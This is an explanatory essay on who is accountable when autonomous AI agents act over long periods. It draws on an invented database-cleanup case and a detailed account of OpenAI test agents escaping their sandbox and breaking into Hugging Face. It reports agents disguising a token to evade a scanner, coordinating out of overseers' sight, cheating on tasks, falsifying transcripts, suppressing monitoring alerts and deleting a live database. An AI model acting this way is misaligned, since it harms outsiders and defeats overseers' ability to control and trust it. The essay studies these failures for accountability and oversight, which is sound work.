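# Accountability for autonomous AI agents that act over long periods

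## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for what an agent did over hours or days?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the person to act on its answer, an agent sends the email, changes the file or places the order itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's account of its own internal use, describes models whose actions unfold over hours, days or even weeks. Nobody can approve each of those actions as it happens. When the work harms someone, people want to know who could have stopped it and who is accountable for it. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain what happened, submit to judgement for it and bear the consequences.

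An invented case shows where the terms apply. A company that sells hearing aids by post has 80,000 customer records, many of them duplicates. On Monday morning its sales administrator gives an agent one week to tidy the database by merging duplicates, correcting addresses and removing dead entries. The IT manager has set up an account that lets the agent change and delete records and send updates to an outside mailing firm. Within an hour the agent adopts a rule that two records with the same surname and phone number belong to one customer. The rule works for most pairs but wrongly merges the records of family members and former couples. On Wednesday the agent sends the merged addresses to the mailing firm. On Thursday evening the firm posts the quarterly statements, and a statement showing one woman's new address goes to the former husband she moved away from.

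### The agent and the run

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives a usable list of parts. A language model does the planning. Written instructions set its role and limits, memory keeps information for later steps, and tools connect it to other systems. Access controls, human approvals and logs surround these parts. Engineers often distinguish the model from the surrounding software, which Chen, Wang and Qu call the harness in *The Horizon Gap* (2026). The harness runs the loop that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes, retries failed steps and starts helper agents. One organisation may supply the model and another the harness, so either could be called the agent's builder.

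A run is one continuous piece of work, from the instruction until the agent stops. The model reads the task and picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. The week of tidying might contain twenty thousand such rounds. The transcript is the stored record of the reasoning, actions and results.

In the technical sense, a long horizon refers more to dependent steps than to elapsed time. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. They distinguish this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether the system retains information between steps. The distinction matters in practice because a week of work can exceed what the model can take in, so the harness summarizes the earlier steps, and the summary can omit details. If the administrator wrote on Monday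 that the agent must leave alone any customer with a privacy flag, and Wednesday's summary omits that sentence, the agent continues without the instruction. OpenAI reports a related weakness in its models, which retained instructions less well in long runs and had to be trained specifically to do better.

An agent's early mistakes also spread through its later actions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of more than 3,100 runs across several families of models, found this with mistakes in dividing up a task. The runs came from a benchmark built to diagnose failure, so they are a poor guide to how often deployed agents go wrong. But the same thing happens in the database case, where a single matching rule from Monday morning shapes thousands of merges.

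A reviewer who opens one of those merges will probably see nothing odd. In a more deliberate case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked a model from using an access token, a kind of digital key, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when it needed the token. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

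Long runs often involve helper agents. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that current harnesses already let helpers execute or review parts of the work in isolated contexts. In the example, the main agent might hand the mailing updates to a helper, which receives a list of addresses but no information about how the main agent arrived at them. The company authorised the main agent, which then authorised the helper. This sequence of authorisations, from a person to an agent and then to other agents, is called a delegation chain.

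### The parties, and what each can do and see

IMDA divides the supply chain into model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool providers, deployers and end users. Five parties are enough for most purposes, though one organisation can fill several of these roles. They include the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which puts the agent into use and sets its permissions; and the user, who gives the instruction.

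| Party | In the database case | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company that trained the model | Training, built-in limits, the means by which an agent can pause and ask | Traffic to its own servers, if it hosts the model; little about whether a merge is correct |
| Deployer | The hearing-aid company, through its IT manager | Permissions, approvals, logging, the off-switch | The database and, if it keeps one, the transcript |
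| User | The sales administrator | The instruction, and whatever approvals the deployer leaves to her | Progress reports and whatever the interface shows |
| Provider of a tool or service | The mailing firm | Which requests it accepts, and how fast it acts on them | Incoming requests and the account that sent them |
| Affected outsider | The woman whose address leaked | Nothing in the run | The consequence, after the event |

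Much depends on the deployer's choices. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents and concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is configured, not only on the model. All twelve kinds of failure they identified occurred at both low and high autonomy. The incidents come from two public repositories that rely on media reports, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

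*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies an agent's autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The same agent can work at any of the five levels without changes to its model or tools. In the database case, the administrator is close to an observer, probably without having thought about it.

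Outsiders affected by an agent's actions are in the worst position to find out who is responsible. Wang and colleagues recount a 2025 case in which Kiro, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. Even a technically competent outsider sees only its own side of the events. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that an affected service can record the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, yet still be unable to identify the company that supplied the model, the session or the customer behind them. Deployers who buy an agent from a vendor face a milder version of this problem because, as IMDA warns, they may have limited sight of what it does with their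 data.

### Accountability, responsibility, liability and attribution

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) finds substantial evidence that the disciplines share no definition of accountability. Many of them still start from the 2007 definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, which *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026) adds that there must be standards to judge by, and warns against treating accountability as a synonym for transparency.

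Suppose the woman complains to the data-protection authority. The authority is the forum, the company is the actor, and data-protection law supplies the standard. The authority can ask the company how the address got out, dispute its answer and impose a fine. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses much the same test, asking whether the forum can obtain information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and finds that too many of today's AI systems fail it. The agent in the example fails the third condition. One can ask it why it merged the records, and its reply may be useful evidence, but a fine would have no effect on it. IMDA accordingly holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

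Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns what a person deserves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable, which means others can properly ask for one's reasons, from being blameworthy, which means others can fittingly resent one. The IT manager is answerable for the permissions she set. She might justify them by explaining that removing dead entries requires the power to delete and that she kept backups. Or she might offer an excuse, such as that another department had added the connection to the mailing firm without telling her. She is open to blame only if both replies fail. Sometimes everyone involved has an adequate justification or excuse. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame, which are knowledge and control.

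Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty. It can exist without blame, since in many legal systems a company may owe compensation even though none of its employees did anything wrong.

All of these judgements depend on attribution, which means finding out after the event which agent, step, person or organisation an outcome came from. *SARC* (2026) lists the questions to answer: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with what tool, and under whose authority. In the database case, the administrator requested the action, the main agent planned it, and the mailing helper executed it through the connection to the mailing firm, under the authority the IT manager had granted. A log entry reading "agent updated addresses" would leave out most of this.

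Observing an agent closely is not enough to hold someone accountable for what it did. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) notes that one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". The action must be linked to the agent, and the agent to the person or organisation it acts for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the second link to the number plate that ties a car to its driver. AI agents are not legal entities, the paper points out, so a legal entity must be answerable for the action. Because thousands of customers may use the same model at once, the trace must also identify the instance, meaning the particular copy working for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Even a complete trace does not settle how responsibility should be divided. Chan and colleagues note that the employee using an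 agent, the managers reviewing its actions and the corporation might each bear some of it.

"Responsibility" also covers duties that people hold before anything happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to build mechanisms that make an agent pause and request human input, and for deployers to match the degree of intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action. For the hearing-aid company, that could have meant an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a decision, before any address left the company. Someone can neglect such a duty without causing harm. If the mailing firm's printers had broken down on Thursday, no one would have been hurt, but the company would still have neglected its duty.

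### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often demand "human oversight" without specifying whether the human must be able to stop anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose a clearer distinction between control and oversight. Control means operational measures that prevent a failure before or during the work. Oversight means detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid the next one, either after the event or at the level of policy. They allow for mixed cases, such as an alarm that summons a person, but insist that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control.

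Papers differ on what oversight includes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts real-time monitoring and overriding the agent as parts of oversight, while *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. The most useful distinction here is the plain one, that control is being able to stop an action and oversight is watching and reviewing.

At the hearing-aid company, an account that cannot delete records is a form of control, and so is the off-switch. The IT manager exercises oversight when she reads Tuesday's log on Wednesday. She could have the log without the switch and see bad merges she can't stop, or have the switch without the log and no reason to use it. Manheim and Homewood caution that meaningful oversight does not by itself guarantee that anyone will have to answer for the result.

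### The intervention window

Control over an agent is useful only if the intervention window is longer than the response time. The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment the harm can no longer be prevented. The response time is how long people need to notice the trouble, understand it, decide what to do and stop the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out nearly the same sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and adds that the steps can overlap. An automatic limit can act on a warning before anyone understands it. OpenAI's newer monitor can pause the session in this way and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue.

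In the database case, the first visible sign comes on Tuesday morning, when a customer service clerk opens a record that contains two first names. The window closes on Thursday evening, when the statements go into the post. The clerk takes the record for a typing error and mentions it a day later. The IT manager reads the message on Thursday, works out the cause by lunch and switches the agent off in the afternoon. She acts within the window, but the letters still go out because the mailing firm has had the addresses since Wednesday. To stop them, she needed to telephone the firm. Switching off an agent does not necessarily stop the harm, and the longer a run has gone on, the more of its effects may lie in systems that the off-switch does not reach.

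A single run can also have several windows. The company can restore the deleted records for as long as it keeps its backups, but it cannot recall a letter that someone has read. When an error becomes visible also depends on who is looking. The transcript contained the faulty rule from Monday morning on, so a person or program reading it would have had over a day longer than the clerk to act.

Sometimes people have no chance to intervene. Wang and colleagues cite the coding agent of the software company Replit, which in July 2025 deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. When sorting their incidents, the researchers eventually separated cases with no timely intervention from cases in which the intervention or the handover to a human failed, because the user had different options in each.

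## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and who could have stopped them?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted about two and a half days. The first signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier, and OpenAI staff had seen some of them. Most of what outsiders know about those staff comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave.

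The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store.

Many of the tasks are impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its surroundings and contact others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the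 rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI had trained the models, set the permissions and assigned the tasks, which made it developer, deployer and user at once. It was therefore clearly the company that could have stopped the runs. It is much harder to say who inside OpenAI could have done so and what they knew at the time.

### May: an internal team sees the messages

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a task that required files it could reach only through the internet. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software store, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May more agents found such notes and began adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May agents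 were reaching the internet through the store.

OpenAI reports that around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. Someone at the company could have halted a training run, but OpenAI does not say whether the team could have done so itself.

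OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the same store and the messages in it, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI confirms that the model behind most of the attack trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Its later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced this model. Besides losing time, the inaction in May probably let a later model learn from the same conditions.

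### 27 June: on-call staff let the run continue

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

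Two weeks before the break-in, the responders had already noticed the trouble and understood much of it, so speed was not the problem. They made the wrong decision, and OpenAI does not explain why. Perhaps they expected attacks in a test of attacking skills and took the alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which points to this explanation.

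It is also unclear whose decision it was. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised", but does not say whether they could have stopped the run themselves or could only make a recommendation to the researchers in charge. Among other repairs, OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or terminate activity in such an incident, so its own staff were probably unsure about this in June.

### 5 to 7 July: OpenAI repairs the store and restarts the test

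Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. That day they took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' logins. OpenAI paused some evaluations, brought a rebuilt store online with tighter limits, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of the software. The responders evidently had the authority to shut down a shared service and used it within hours.

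But they treated the incident as a software vulnerability. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at this point about the message board or what the communication between agents meant, although an internal team had seen the board in May and on-call responders had seen it in June.

On 7 July OpenAI approved restarting the paused evaluations. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues name the person who approved it. This was probably the easiest chance to stop the agents, because the evaluations would have stayed paused if nobody had acted. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents were on the internet again.

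### 11 to 13 July: the intrusion

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started the message board that the others would use for the attack. On 10 July, one of the agents found working logins of Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the rest. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

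OpenAI and its outside investigators disagree about why the agents broke in. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), also thought the intrusion was an attempt to get test answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but they assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. On either account, no person asked for the attack. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw, and the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

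OpenAI reports no alert between the restart and 19 July. It had authority over the runs but apparently did not know what the agents were doing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but controlled only its own servers and keys. On 13 July it locked out the remaining agents and asked Modal, a cloud company where the agents had set up a staging post, to do the same.

By then the attack had already shrunk, for a reason nobody has explained. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones that had been coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline, but they do not know which process or why. It may well have been luck, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person saw the attack and shut the agents down.

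### 16 to 20 July: two companies investigate the same break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose agents these were. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it had not determined which model powered them, or whether the attackers had rented a model from a provider or run a freely available one themselves.

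The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's timeline lists this contact under 16 July.) Anyone at OpenAI who knew of the takeover on 5 July and read the disclosure had a reason to ask whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, but OpenAI does not report that anyone asked. Its test was still running, and agents were still attacking the company's internal systems.

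At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity connected with the software store. This alert finally led responders to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys for other systems, and created another administrator account. As before, the responders had the authority to act, and this time they used it against the runs themselves, though they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

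OpenAI found out about the break-in on 20 July, more or less by accident. Its agents had been storing files in a stranger's account at another company. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that it suspected its agents were responsible, and went public on 21 July.

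Nine days had passed since the first data left Hugging Face, although each company already had part of the answer. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July, before the break-in, Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Neither company has said when Hugging Face's investigators noticed the OpenAI server in their evidence, or whether they considered calling OpenAI.

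The model kept running after OpenAI stopped the test. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July, staff found one more version still running and shut it down.

### How investigators pieced the events together

Hugging Face worked from the traces the agents had left on its systems. It recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the company's later technical timeline. The longer duration probably includes preparations that began on 9 July. Early press reports gave rougher figures, such as the tens of thousands of actions reported in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

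Hugging Face used AI for much of the analysis. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the safety limits of closed commercial models blocked them from handling the attack material, ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports. The company had to switch to an open model that it could run and adapt itself. An outsider without the skill to do that would have had a much harder time analyzing the attack.

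OpenAI had access to the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and it used AI models to search millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings. Its report is therefore the fullest account of the incident, though OpenAI is also the company with the most to lose from it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and the contents of the main message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages from the board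 at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Nobody could read all of that in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of credits that OpenAI provided free. They say these analysts were often unreliable. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying about the evidence, but they are not confident that they would have. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale as far as Wijk and colleagues could see.

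### What nobody outside OpenAI has checked

The outside investigation was narrower than the label "independent" might suggest. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages in May and the response of 19 July. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later, so the investigation barely covered the alert of 27 June. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, and all seven concerned the models, the agents and the test. The investigation's scope did not include whether the safeguards worked or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

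The outside report is good evidence of how the agents organised themselves and why. But OpenAI is the only source on the human decisions of 27 June, 5 July and 7 July, which are central to who could have stopped the runs, and it has not named anyone involved. Parts of its account are easier to believe because they count against the company, such as the advice not to stop and its leaders' ignorance. OpenAI also admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still separately reviewing how it handled them.

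OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the report to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while the investigators' private version quoted more than a hundred. The investigators, who took no fee, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

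OpenAI now has AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions while they work. OpenAI writes that if the current version had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim needs particular care because OpenAI is judging its own monitor in hindsight. It has published no test to support the claim and no figure for how often the monitor raises false alarms, and the outside investigators had no mandate to examine the claim.

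Even if the claim is right, paging staff earlier would have protected Hugging Face only if they had stopped the run. The staff on call on 27 June received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue. This is presumably why OpenAI has also adopted rules on when its staff must pause a run.

### The official inquiries

In early August, within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). One of their public accounts, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly says that OpenAI had released the experimental model, which the company had used only internally.

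On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group also alleges the company knew its agents were out of control.

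California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and filed his own lawsuit on 16 November. Hugging Face had preferred not to go to court, according to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's own report contains examples of both, since the on-call staff in June saw the message board but did not think it serious enough to stop the run, and the leaders in July did not know it was there.

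According to Xinhua, the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to the state's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27 of them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks. If the figure is right, outsiders had heard of only about a third of the cases. OpenAI's main assurance is better monitoring, but it reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta notes this report, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

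OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The state has named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no employees, and has left room to name a hundred more defendants later. By mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

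## Why is responsibility hard to place after a long run?

Saying that OpenAI should answer for the break-in at Hugging Face is easy, but deciding which person there deserves blame is much harder. The team that saw the agents' messages in May may not have had the power to stop the run. The on-call staff in June understood much of the problem but misjudged it. The person who approved the restart on 7 July may never have heard of the message board. Philosophers wrote about this kind of case well before such agents existed.

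### What blame requires

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person helped to cause it, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions of moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, but these three are enough to show why responsibility is hard to place after a long run.

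Causation is the easiest condition to meet. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts someone as a cause if what they did, or failed to do, was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. By this test, the leak at the hearing-aid company has at least five human causes. The administrator asked for the tidying, the IT manager let the agent send updates, the clerk took two first names for a typing error, the mailing firm posted the statements, and the AI company trained a model that adopted a careless rule. Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm does not by itself make anyone blameworthy, and warn that people often scapegoat whoever is causally closest to it.

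The other two conditions, knowledge and control, rule out most of the five. Blame requires both at the same time, but in a long run they often belong to different people, or to the same person at different times. The administrator could foresee that the agent would make some mistakes, but could hardly have foreseen that it would send one woman's new address to her former husband. The IT manager had full control over the mailing connection on Monday, when nothing suggested a leak. By Thursday she knew about the bad merges, but the addresses had already left her systems.

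### Many hands

One explanation is the number of people involved. In a 1980 paper on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In AIhub's summary of his idea, responsibility in a complex organisation spreads across so many people that no individual seems accountable for what they do together.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts her warning that four barriers were eroding accountability in societies that increasingly relied on computers. The barriers were many hands, the habits of accepting bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and the freedom of software companies to own their products without being liable for them. Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured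 patients. Companies write software in teams and build on code from other teams, so even a fatal fault may not be the work of one person.

An agent usually increases the number of people involved, because one company may supply the model, another the harness and a third the tools. But responsibility can also be hard to place within one company, as in the OpenAI case. OpenAI's staff together had most of the information they needed to stop the agents, but perhaps nobody with the authority to stop them had enough of it.

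Investigators can often work out who was responsible in such cases. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) points out that inquiries, inquests and tribunals have repeatedly distributed responsibility for disasters with many causes, at least in legal and practical terms. California's subpoena to OpenAI begins such an inquiry, which may yet identify the people responsible.

### The responsibility gap

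When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find those at fault. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a harder case, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody at fault.

Matthias argues that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for it as long as it works as described, because she knows from the manual what it will do and so has control over it. If it does something else, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour in response to what it encounters, and no manual can describe those changes in advance. For Matthias, responsibility requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer of a learning machine meets those conditions, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

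One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. The lift learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, then runs into a small child. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

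Most current agents don't learn in quite this way. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that a language model often retains nothing from one call to the next unless developers build that continuity around it. But agents' behavior is similarly hard to predict. By Wednesday, the hearing-aid company's agent is working from its own notes and in a database it has already changed. OpenAI's agents also acted on messages other agents had left for them, so nobody could have written a manual for either run on the first day.

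### What a long run adds

Matthias expected agents to widen the responsibility gap, because they act out of their creator's sight and the creator may learn of a fault only much later.

People often grant a permission long before it leads to harm. On Monday, the IT manager gave the agent access to the mailing firm so that it could pass on corrected addresses, which was a sensible decision at the time. Two days later, the agent used the same access to pass on addresses it had got wrong. Her decision helped to cause the leak, but a fair judgment of it has to consider what she could have known when she made it. At OpenAI, the shared login that let agents leave each other messages was in use by mid-May, two months before the attack. Whoever chose a shared login was probably thinking about convenience and had no reason to expect 1,200 agents to plan a break-in.

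Sometimes no single step is wrong, so investigators cannot trace the harm to one bad decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* imagines an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group and handles dozens of items an hour. It declines low-priority meetings, as she wants. Over time it turns down so many requests from one student that he loses his supervision. Each refusal would look reasonable to a reviewer. Checking every refusal would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a periodic review of the overall pattern may come too late for the student.

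When there is a clear error, people may discover it late. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that people increasingly oversee agents only from time to time. When the harm appears, the error may be days old and thousands of steps back, and the person on duty has often changed since the agent made it.

Instructions can also change during a run. Suppose the administrator tells the agent on Tuesday never to merge records with different first names, but a helper agent continues with the list it received on Monday. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* warns that a correction can spread so slowly that the next review covers work the agent did before the correction took effect. A reviewer might conclude that the agent had ignored the new rule, even though the helper had never received it.

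Now suppose the AI company replaces the model on Wednesday. The new model applies a matching rule that the old model adopted. The developer may be right when it says that the new model followed the notes it found, and that the old one made a small error which the customer had two days to correct. The customer may also be right when it says that nobody told it about the replacement.

### Why punishing the agent doesn't help

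If no person meets the conditions of blame, blaming the agent achieves little, even though it took the harmful step. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why. An employee with access to important systems knows that she could lose her job, her professional standing or even her liberty if she misuses them, and this influences her before she acts. An agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but these are repairs to a machine, and the prospect of them puts no comparable pressure on the agent while it is choosing what to do. DeBardeleben uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which the agent acts and the people and organisations around it bear the consequences.

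His main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist who knowingly did either would risk her reputation. The agent may predict as well as she can that the change will hide the problem, but it doesn't have to bear the consequences as she does, and it may still make the change if its deployment rewards finished jobs strongly enough.

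Future AI systems might care about their own continued operation, and penalties could then deter them. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would make them safer, because an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. The Hugging Face attack gives this worry some support. According to the outside investigators, the agents expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, so they tried to find out how it worked. A goal and a belief that someone might be checking were enough to prompt this, even without an interest in survival.

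### Is there really a gap?

Some critics say that talk of autonomy hides human choices. DeBardeleben objects to describing OpenAI's model as one that "went rogue", because OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, had reduced its tendency to refuse them, and had relied on containment that failed. He also writes that the system never abandoned its assigned objective. That is too generous to the agents, which recognised that the attack was out of bounds. But he is right about the human choices, and OpenAI's own report lists several more.

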